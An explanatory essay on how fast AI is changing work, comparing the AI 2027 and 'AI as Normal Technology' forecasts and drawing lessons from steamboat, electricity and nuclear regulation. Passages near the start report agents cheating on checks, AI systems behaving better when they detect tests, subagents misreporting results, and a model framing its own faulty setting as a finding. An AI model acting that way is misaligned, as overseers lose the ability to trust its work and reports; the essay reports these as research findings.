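Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report how well AI does the regular tasks of their own organisation, Epoch AI, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back all of the results. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the length of answers so low that 22% of runs returned nothing, and then reported this as a finding about the models.

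The models' record looks worse than it is because Epoch removes tasks that AI has mastered. Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. A score on the remaining tasks therefore doesn't measure what share of all Epoch's work AI can do. Still, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), a follow-up in November, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Two of the six led the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR used Anthropic's version of that index to measure acceleration.

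The models in the October test did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to learn from, but when asked for a graphic in that style it produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer produced a clean and simple one. Hong and colleagues think the shortfall helps explain why AI's economic effect lags behind its test scores. A result below the standard can still be useful, but a person has to find and fix the mistakes, so Epoch can hand over a task completely only when a model meets the standard.

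### When agents cheat

An agent can also pass a check without doing the work. METR's staff look for this in every time-horizon test, flagging suspicious runs by hand and with software. Several people then review each flagged run, and METR rescores the affected ones.

An employer who lets agents work unsupervised has no such reviewers. Even if an agent cheated in only 1% of its jobs, independently each time, a firm that gave it a hundred jobs would have a 63% chance of at least one case of cheating.

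Tests may also understate the problem because, as METR notes, AI systems typically detect tests and behave better during them. The CRUX team found no significant cheating in its agents' logs, although seven of eleven co-authors had expected the agents to pick out flattering results. Instead, the agents started with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence went against them. One agent did carelessly save an access token, a kind of password, in the project's files. Subagents, the helpers that the main agent started, misreported results five times, and the main agent caught every case.

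### Why checkable work came first

Developers train models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and so needs a way to tell success from failure. Tests do this for code, and proof checkers do it for mathematics. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in these two fields, and warned that capabilities may have accelerated less in work that is harder to verify. These checks also help an agent while it works, because it can see that an attempt failed and try again without asking anyone.

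On tasks like these, AI chooses its own steps through work that would take a skilled person days, which no steam engine or spreadsheet could do. This is a difference in kind, even though people still have to pick the task and build the means of checking the result. It matters less in the many jobs where success depends on a client's or a manager's opinion. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended work. The results so far are better evidence that the gap exists than that it is growing, because few open-ended tests have covered several generations of models.

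The gap could close if an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, because developers could then use it to train agents in the judgement they lack. In the CRUX test, AI reviewers raised many of the same faults as the human experts, though they mixed serious faults with trivial ones. But the experts had rejected both papers, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the AI reviewers had recognised poor work or would have rejected anything.

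## Forecasts from both sides and how they have fared

In April 2025 two groups published long forecasts that people still treat as opposite sides of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to transform the economy over decades. Two weeks earlier, a small research group called the AI Futures Project had published *AI 2027*, a story in which AI takes over AI research and becomes far more capable than people by the end of 2027. Twenty months later, some of what each group expected can be checked, but this gives less evidence for one side over the other than readers might hope, because the two groups agreed about most of what the first few years would look like.

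### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Their forecast rests on a claim about cause and effect. A better model changes nothing outside the laboratory until somebody turns it into a product, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange themselves around it. Narayanan laid out the four stages in a World Bank talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay:

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
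|---|---|---|---|
| New methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | Trials of how much it helps people | Making something that mostly works reliable |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning curves, worries about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

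Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends least on slow progress in methods. They do suspect that AI researchers follow fashion, which could slow progress, as when the field sidelined neural networks for decades. But they expect AI's effects to be slow even if methods improve arbitrarily fast, so they don't count a disappointing model as support for their view. When interest in their essay jumped after the release of GPT-5, they called this strange in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, because one product update isn't evidence of how fast organisations change.

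Products take longer because mistakes in the real world can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned in a few hours by playing against itself, since losing a game is harmless. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which a better car can drive in harder conditions and so collect better data. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving engineers could add at each step. Products can also be delayed because a system may have to learn unwritten know-how afresh at each firm.

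Early adoption is slow in a way that user counts don't show, because people often don't use the new capabilities they have access to. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, in which a company can make a new model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, from diffusion, which is what people then do with it. Nearly a year after OpenAI gave ChatGPT users models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day.

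The delay is longest where a mistake can ruin someone's life. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about fifty uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals or how they will behave, such as who will commit another crime. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. There is good reason for this caution. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected diagnoses that doctors had already made.

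The factories Paul David studied illustrate the adaptation stage, which can stall completely. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the enormous cost of keeping it.

The stages also depend on one another. Developers need data from users to make a product reliable, and cautious users hold off until it is reliable. This took several decades with electricity, computers and the internet, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. The four stages explain why there is a delay, but the estimate of its length comes from these historical cases, and Comin and Hobijn found shorter lags for newer technologies. The fifty prediction tools are also an unrepresentative sample, because a hospital or court has to buy and approve such a tool, whereas a doctor can open a chatbot without waiting for either.

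### The AI 2027 story and its authors' reply

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others. In the story, the leading AI company automates coding and then the rest of its research, which takes it to superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best people at practically everything) within a single year, 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote that they were highly uncertain. Lifland says in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, that they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing, meaning the date he thought as likely to be too early as too late.

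The AI Futures Project answered Narayanan and Kapoor a few months later in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expects recursive self-improvement to begin within 2 to 10 years and to produce models so capable that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

They also dispute the claim that AI will diffuse slowly. They think Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious adopters, while the boldest ones set the pace. They concede that no good AI tool for predicting sepsis exists, but cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for hospital approval. Their story requires only three groups to adopt AI quickly: the AI companies, the government and the armed forces. The companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone.

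The evidence about doctors is weak. Narayanan and Kapoor point to an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, one point more than the year before. The two surveys evidently used different questions. The point about AI companies is much stronger, since METR's assessment suggests that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic.

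On the speed limits, the AI Futures Project compares self-driving cars with teenagers, who learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice. The cars took much longer because the software learned little from each mile, and the group sees no reason future AI should share that weakness. If a system needed ten examples where today's needs ten thousand, the long feedback loop would shorten too.

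The teenagers have a head start, since they spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Still, the reply works fairly well for driving, and probably for booking travel. It is weaker where something other than data causes the delay. A drug trial has to last until the patients' condition changes, however quickly the researchers learn from it, and a lack of examples isn't what has kept air traffic control from changing. The group answers that a superintelligence could remove such obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. That only helps if the superintelligence can be developed without having to overcome those obstacles first.

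They also agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that the automation of AI research will be gradual, but argue that this is not reassuring, because change that happens in small steps can still be dangerously fast.

The two sides also disagree about whether superintelligence is a coherent idea. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that intelligence has no single scale, and that what matters is power, which people have always gained through tools, including AI. The AI Futures Project responds by citing a half-serious 2017 paper in which Garfinkel and colleagues use the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. They ask, for example, whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, and whether to judge by height, weight or volume. Such questions matter in close cases, but a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person.

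The joke refutes the argument about definitions but not the empirical claim that in most real tasks people with good tools are already close to the limit of what anyone could do. Narayanan and Kapoor expected this to hold for forecasting political events and for persuading people to act against their own interests.

### What the two groups agree on

In July 2025 members of both groups spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and found none. Nicholas Carlini, who was also there, then drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which both groups signed and Asterisk published in November.

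Both groups expect AI to behave like a normal technology until there is strong AGI, which they define as AI that can do virtually everything people can do, as well as the best of them but faster and more cheaply. Both think the world would stop being normal if strong AGI arrived within a decade. They disagree about whether a company could build it inside its own lab. *AI 2027* argues that AI research can largely automate itself. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from the outside world, at the outside world's pace. *Lab vs. Life*, an article in the Second Thoughts newsletter, frames the disagreement as whether AGI can come out of an "ivory tower".

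The two sides' expectations for the next few years overlap. Both thought AI might match experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably at the end of 2029. They also agreed that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029 and that AI would matter at least as much as the internet. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years, and the other group does not.

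They agreed on policy too. Neither group would let today's AI control critical systems. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers, and they want governments to hire enough experts to follow what the companies are doing. They also want governments to watch for a company automating its own research in secret, the possibility that divides them most. They still disagree about how well people could control AI much more capable than themselves.

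Both groups predicted gradual adoption and small job losses up to 2029, so the payroll and survey evidence of the past four years gives little reason to favor either forecast.

### How AI 2027 has done

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It estimated that measurable quantities had progressed at roughly 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, but the group trusts that figure less.

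The story's rapid phase runs from the start to the end of 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expects somewhat slower progress than this, before counting help from AI itself, because computing and staff can't keep growing as fast as they have.

Their own forecasts had moved later by then. The *Common Ground* article gives these medians for strong AGI:

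| | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Larsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 2033 |

In 2026 the group reversed direction and began shortening its timelines. It tracks a nearer milestone, an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than give it up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), shortened them slightly more. Forecasters should revise when the evidence changes, but swings of a year or more within months are a reason to treat any single date with caution.

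Some predictions came true early. The Pentagon signs contracts with AI companies in late 2026 in the story, but it actually signed $800 million worth with four of them in mid-2025. A commenter who helped with the scoring writes on Second Thoughts that AI companies' revenue is also running ahead of the story.

The most important prediction is how much AI speeds up AI research, because the rest of the story follows from it. It scored only 17% in February, mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the speed-up, but by the autumn it looked much better. In the story, the leading company's model can double the pace of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026, and its successor can triple it in January 2027. By Cotra's arithmetic, METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026 implies that algorithms were improving two to three times as fast as before. On this measure, the real speed-up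 seems to have caught up with the one in the story. The comparison is loose, because METR measured progress against an earlier period, while the story measures it against a world with no AI help, and AI may not account for all of the speed-up.

No evidence so far tests the next part of the forecast, in which faster research leads to superintelligence and then to a transformed world. Kokotajlo's record is a reason to doubt the transformed world more than the technology. His 2021 forecast, "What 2026 looks like", made technical predictions that Narayanan and Kapoor call "eerily accurate", but its predictions about effects on society were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change, as he has conceded.

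### How Narayanan and Kapoor have done

Narayanan and Kapoor told the *AI 2027* forecasters that 2027 would look pretty much like 2025. That still seems about right for jobs, productivity and daily life, but their more specific predictions have held up less well.

They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections. AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) that AI systems took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest that no AI had won before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

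The prediction therefore still holds, but narrowly. The gap between the bots and the human forecasters shrank from about 20 points in spring 2025 to close to zero in both spring and summer 2026. If good forecasters are already near the limit of what anyone can foresee, the bots should catch up but not pull ahead, and the two level rounds fit that pattern so far. A clear and lasting lead for the bots would refute the idea. The test will also become harder to interpret, because human teams can use AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor count that as human ability.

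Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had limited their prediction to persuading people to act against their own interests, and had said beforehand that charitable giving is a poor test because people often give willingly. Their prediction therefore stands as worded, but almost entirely because of that limit.

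In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue with Cotra, Narayanan accepted that a general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026 would change his assessment. He reasoned that assistants, like self-driving cars, should need a long period of failing in front of real users.

Such products now exist. OpenAI's agents, called Dots, browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 and opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg said Meta's rival agent, Muse, had more than 10 million accounts in the United States and Canada within about six weeks, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

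In Narayanan and Kapoor's terms, 10 million accounts are deployment, but the condition was that the assistant works. Judging that would take evidence on how often Dots or Muse finishes an errand correctly and how many people still trust it with their email after three months. The speed of the launch does count against the idea that such products need many years of practice first.

Some of the expectations the two groups shared have held up better than others. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would not be able to work alone for long periods, and that in early 2029 it would still be unable to discover new science independently. OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem ten months after the article appeared. People chose the problem, and some would say mathematics isn't science, but neither group seems to have expected anything like it so soon. In May 2026 Google announced that a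 team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Stephan Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and two co-authors criticized the announcement in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They noted that the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and that Google released neither the code nor the logs, but they accepted the project as further evidence that agents can now work for very long periods on certain tasks.

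### The November 2026 position

Narayanan and Kapoor restated their view with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026, when the three announced a research organisation called STABL. Kapoor and colleagues sort opinions about AI by how seriously people take its power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles in its way. AI executives who expect a century of progress within a few years score high on the first and low on the second. So do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who try to slow AI down because they too think nothing else will stop it. People who want to shield existing professions from AI score low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves high on both.

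Their position is consistent with the 2025 essay, but the emphasis has changed. None of the four theses they list gives a number of decades. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They now plan regular tests for early signs of it, and the CRUX experiment was one such test. They still think it would run into obstacles outside the laboratory.

They also now treat the obstacles as something to work on. If AI speeds up drug discovery, clinical trials will still hold back new medicines. They think most discussions stop there, and they want to know whether regulators could make testing faster, for instance by accepting some computer simulations. If reforms like that succeeded, AI would spread faster than the historical pattern suggests, and their forecast of decades would be too long.

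### AI as a social technology

Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that the debate about how clever AI will become starts from the wrong comparison. They compare large models with writing, markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a bureaucracy condenses people into categories that an office can act on. A large model similarly condenses the text and images that people have produced, and like prices and categories, it loses a lot of information.

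On this view, AI should have effects like those of earlier social technologies, such as fights over who profits from the information and new institutions to correct the distortions. The comparison doesn't yield dates, so nobody can score it as they can *AI 2027*. It also fits a chatbot better than an agent that files a tax return. Its one advantage over the comparison with electricity is that markets and bureaucracies, like AI, produce results that no single person chose.

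### What economists expect

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed an open letter about AI and the economy. Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham of METR organised it (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). The signatories open by saying that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did (Newsday, 2026). They ask for "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing people (MIT Stone Center, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). When the letter came out, Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, made the case for a break from the historical pattern, arguing that steam, electricity and computers gave societies decades to adapt, while AI may give them a few years.

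The letter shows that many prominent economists no longer treat a break as a fringe idea. It is poor evidence of how likely they think one is, because someone who puts the chance at one in ten could still sign a statement worded with "may" and "could." Acemoglu, who signed, commented publicly on redirecting AI so that workers benefit but did not mention timing.

Economists were more divided, and on the whole calmer, when asked for a forecast. A month before the letter, The Wall Street Journal surveyed 16 leading economists about AI and jobs, according to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Eight expected no net change, five expected net losses and three expected net growth. The sample was small, and the question was about the net effect, so the eight could include economists who expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs and create as many elsewhere.

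## How earlier technologies were regulated

The continuity view depends on laws and institutions catching up with AI, as they eventually did with earlier technologies. How long that took and how well the rules worked varied widely. One of the best-documented cases is the steamboat boiler, the subject of the first federal safety law in the United States.

### Boilers on American rivers

Steamboats began commercial service on the Hudson in 1807, and boiler explosions killed about 3,270 Americans between 1816 and 1848. Charleston ordered inspections in 1837, but boats soon travelled beyond any one city's jurisdiction. Congress acted only after the *Moselle* disaster of April 1838, when the captain wanted to show off the boat's speed as it left Cincinnati and all four boilers burst at once. *Blood and Steam* (White, 2019) puts the death toll at 81, while other accounts put it at about 150.

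Congress responded ten weeks later with the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Judges appointed inspectors, who certified whether a boiler was "sound and fit for use", but Congress gave them no test for this. The boat's owner paid each inspector five dollars a visit, which gave inspectors little reason to be strict. Congress also relied on the courts. An explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and crew members whose carelessness killed someone faced up to ten years' hard labour. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages.

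Engineers also didn't understand why boilers burst. After an explosion killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to find out, and its researchers blew up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that the water broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. But the Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the report, and few people on the rivers knew of it.

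Most steamboat explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. The fire kept burning, the water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. An 1832 bill would have banned crews from raising steam while stopped without enough water in the boiler. It failed, and Congress didn't require a steady water supply for another twenty years.

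In August 1852, after another run of steamboat disasters, the U.S. Congress set exact standards. Once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water and pump it up to a pressure above the one allowed in service. Water barely expands when a boiler splits, so a weak one would fail the test without exploding. A new high-pressure boiler of standard size, made from quarter-inch iron, could work at 110 pounds per square inch, and inspectors tested it at 165. Boats needed pumps that worked even when the boat was stopped. Pilots and engineers needed licences, and inspectors, whom the government now paid, could put one safety valve out of the crew's reach. In return, owners got Congress to drop the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

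Langlois and colleagues estimated explosions and traffic on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries. Averaging their yearly rates gives:

| Period | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–38, mostly before the first Act | 34.2 | 286 |
| 1839–52, under the first Act | 9.3 | 88 |
| 1853–60, under the second Act | 2.3 | 28 |

Explosion rates were lower under each Act, but they had been falling since the 1820s. Gauges improved, and a separate pump that kept running at the dock came into wide use shortly before 1852, with no law requiring it. After allowing for this trend, the researchers found no measurable effect from the 1838 Act, but they did find one from the 1852 Act. Projecting the earlier trend forward gives about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, and the actual number was 47.

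Checks that assigned the law to other years showed no break in 1848 or 1850, and weaker ones in 1854 and 1856. The law explains this pattern better than the new pumps do. But the gap between projected and actual explosions narrowed from 22 against 5 in 1853 to 10 against 6 in 1860, so the law may partly have brought forward improvements that were coming anyway.

Supporters of the law made bigger claims at the time. In *The New Steamboat Law*, a letter in Scientific American, a man who had campaigned for the law wrote that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi system in the law's first seven months, against more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. Langlois and colleagues' figures, which cover only explosions, imply about 240 deaths in all of 1852 and 10 in 1853. Later in the decade, Scientific American's *Mississippi Explosions* again called the boats "floating coffins". Explosions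 were still rare, but the 18 between 1858 and 1860 killed an average of about 19 people each.

In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* blew up near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, far more than it was built to carry. Over 1,700 died. The bad repair and the overcrowding should both have kept the boat from leaving, and Congress responded in 1871 mainly by changing who enforced the rules. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a student law review article, recounts that Congress put inspection under one national service and let inspectors limit passenger numbers.

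Congress seems to have regulated steamboats more in response to shock than to the size of the risk. In the 1840s the chance per mile of dying in a steamboat boiler explosion was similar to the chance of dying in a car accident a century later, and it was falling. White concludes that the steamboat laws came from fear of sudden, random death, not from a change in Americans' general views on regulation.

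### Was there a "law of steam"?

The consultant Brian Williamson uses the history of earlier technologies to argue against an AI law. In *AI governance* (2023), he says that steam, electricity and connected computing had no laws of their own. He accepts that governments regulated particular uses, such as railways, when problems arose, but says that nobody had to assess an application before its release.

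The 1852 Act supports the first half of this claim. Congress regulated passenger steamers, but a factory on the riverbank could run the same boiler without federal inspection. The second half is wrong for steamboats. Inspectors had to test a passenger steamer's boilers before anyone used them, and a boat that didn't comply couldn't get its papers. Congress also set standards for the iron and the working pressure, which went well beyond regulating conduct. However, inspectors checked each boat, and nobody had to approve a new type of engine.

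British factories come closest to what Williamson describes. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip reports 209 recorded deaths from boilers on land in the 1840s, 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s. Better records and a growing number of engines account for some of the rise. In 1855 Manchester manufacturers set up a voluntary inspection scheme, partly to keep the government out. By 1870 private inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of the country's 100,000 to 200,000 boilers. The inspectors couldn't shut down a dangerous boiler, and the firms that signed up were often the careful ones.

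Members of Parliament proposed compulsory inspection in 1869 and 1870, without success. The Act passed in 1882 provided only for inquiries after explosions. Yet deaths had been falling since about 1870, even though the number of boilers was growing fast. Bartrip suggests that stronger steel, better riveting, private inspection and more careful managers may explain the decline. Safety improved without a strict law, but only after some 1,400 recorded deaths in three decades. Judging by the American figures, compulsory testing would probably have prevented some of them.

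Britain regulated steam vehicles on its roads, but did it badly. From 1865 a person carrying a red flag had to walk at least sixty yards ahead of any self-propelled vehicle, which could go no faster than four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament had traction engines of twelve to fourteen tons in mind, but the same rules covered the light motor cars of the 1890s until Parliament repealed the flag requirement in 1896. The law can have held back petrol cars for about ten years at most, because practical ones only appeared in the mid-1880s. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* nonetheless repeats the common view that a three-decade delay cost Britain its early lead in cars.

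### Wires, fires and the price of power

Britain had a law specifically for electricity almost from the start. The Electric Lighting Act of 1882 let the Board of Trade, a government department, make safety rules for suppliers and gave local councils the right to buy out private suppliers after 21 years. Parliament extended that period to 42 years in 1888 because investors were staying away. Also in 1882, the British society of electrical engineers published rules for preventing fires, which grew into today's wiring regulations.

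In the United States, insurers were the first to set rules for electrical wiring. New York's fire underwriters issued theirs in 1881 and charged less to insure buildings that followed them. In 1897, engineers, insurers and other trades agreed on a national electrical code, which local governments later wrote into law. By 1898, Underwriters Laboratories, a testing laboratory backed by insurers, was publishing lists of approved fittings.

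British boiler insurers had the same tool, but it worked less well. Many factory owners took out a token policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and Bartrip notes that insurers with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect. A fire insurer could lose the value of a whole building, which is probably why the wiring rules had more force.

After overhead wires caused a series of deaths in New York, the city moved to force high-voltage lines underground, and the electric companies fought back with court injunctions. Over the winter of 1889–90, much of the city's electric lighting was off, and people went back to gas lamps and candles. Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, used the deaths to call for a ban on the alternating current that his rivals sold. He also argued against the obvious remedy of burying dangerous wires of either kind.

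Electricity prices needed different rules, because it is wasteful for two companies to run parallel wires down the same street, but a single company can overcharge. Beginning with Wisconsin and New York in 1907, American states let commissions control what electricity companies charged. Britain had many small suppliers with incompatible systems, so in 1926 Parliament created the Central Electricity Board, which built the national grid and bought power from the most efficient stations first. This intervention probably helped electricity spread faster. Builders everywhere still use the wiring codes, but that is weaker evidence of lives saved than the steamboat figures, which measure accidents per mile travelled.

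### Four technologies since 1945

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), published by the American research organisation RAND, draws lessons for AI by comparing nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Its three themes are agreement on norms, the difference between governing physical and non-physical things, and the need for governments and companies to work together.

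The nuclear case shows the value of having something physical to control. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make and possible to track. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Ten countries have acquired it, according to Vermeer, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up. He counts this as a clear success for governance. Treaties and inspections probably explain much of it, but bombs are also expensive, and many countries that could have built them relied on American protection instead.

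Controlling nuclear information worked much less well. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission, and some journals held papers back. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Soviet physicists noticed the gap in publications and took it as confirmation that a bomb was possible. Similarly, in the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption as if it were a weapon, but anyone could copy the code, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Vermeer advises caution about using encryption as a model for AI.

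Genetic engineering is the usual example of scientists agreeing on norms. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, participants at a meeting in Asilomar, California, almost all of them life scientists, proposed safety rules. In June 1976 these became the basis of federal guidelines for government-funded laboratories. On the evening the guidelines came out, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, opened hearings on whether to allow the work there. A local board of residents met twice a week that autumn and wrote rules that went further than the federal ones and included regular laboratory inspections. The city adopted them in February 1977. Cambridge then became a centre of the biotechnology industry, so strict local rules evidently didn't drive the work away. It's harder to say whether they made it safer, because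 the disaster people feared never happened and may have been unlikely from the start.

Engineers and private organisations did most of the governing of the internet through shared technical standards. Vermeer thinks this approach could suit low-risk AI, while an international system like the nuclear one could suit AI that is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. AI that is dangerous but easy to get might be governed more like genetic engineering. This is sensible, but it leaves readers to decide which description fits AI, which is the hardest step because people disagree about it most.

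### What 43 works took from the bomb

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many propose controlling the supply of advanced computer chips as governments control uranium and plutonium. Critics answer that nuclear bombs are a narrow class of weapon while AI has uses across the economy, that private companies build AI, and that software is hard to detect.

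Hatz replies that the analogy can be useful without being close. It gives researchers a vocabulary for rivalry between states and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One example is the American plan of 1946 to put all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. On that reading, a plan for AI that preserves one country's lead is unlikely to win over that country's rivals.

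This defence makes it hard for the analogy to fail, because Hatz also counts it as a lesson when a nuclear policy turns out not to work for AI. That is reasonable for generating ideas, but it can't show that any particular idea is right. Hatz's selection adds to the problem, since the review includes only works that engage with the nuclear case and make recommendations for AI. A work that found no lessons for AI in nuclear history would probably not be among the 43.

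The nuclear rules also look neater in hindsight than they were. Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where peaceful use ended. Governments negotiated that line and adopted the safeguards that enough countries would accept, even if stricter ones existed.

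### What each lesson assumes

The most common advice drawn from this history is to regulate uses rather than the technology. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* says that governments regulated railway rates and worker safety, not tracks and switches. But Congress did regulate equipment in 1893, when it required American railways to fit air brakes and automatic couplers. Regulating uses also relies on each use having a responsible human operator whom a regulator can find and punish. Even with steamboats this was only partly true, since an owner with no money had little to fear from a lawsuit.

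Learning from accidents works if the harm is visible, if it is limited enough for society to recover, and if there is time to change the rules before the next one. The time that rules took varied widely:

| Technology | In use from | First rules | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| American steamboats | 1807 | 1838, federal inspection | 31 |
| High-pressure boilers in British factories | about 1800 | 1882, inquiries after explosions | about 80 |
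| Electric lighting in New York | about 1880 | 1881, insurers' wiring rules | about 1 |
| Nuclear technology, internationally | 1945 | 1957, International Atomic Energy Agency | 12 |
| Genetic engineering | early 1970s | 1976, American guidelines | under 5 |

The delays depended less on how dangerous each technology was than on whether the people who could write the rules also stood to lose from an accident. Where they did, rules came soonest. Insurers paid for fires, and biologists worked beside their own experiments. Steamboat owners seldom paid for deaths, and the first steamboat rules took a generation. Effective ones took another 14 years.

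Inspection and licensing assume that there is a physical object to inspect, that it changes little between inspections, and that inspectors can tell when it is dangerous. In 1838, steamboat inspectors could examine the boiler but had no useful test for it. Congress added a simple test in 1852, and yearly checks made sense because iron weakens slowly.

Shared standards work only if people agree on what counts as a failure, as they do when faulty wiring burns down a building. Standards also need someone with a reason to enforce them, such as an insurer who would have to pay for that building. Controlling a physical choke point works only if nobody can do without the scarce ingredient or easily make their own, and if the few countries able to supply it cooperate.

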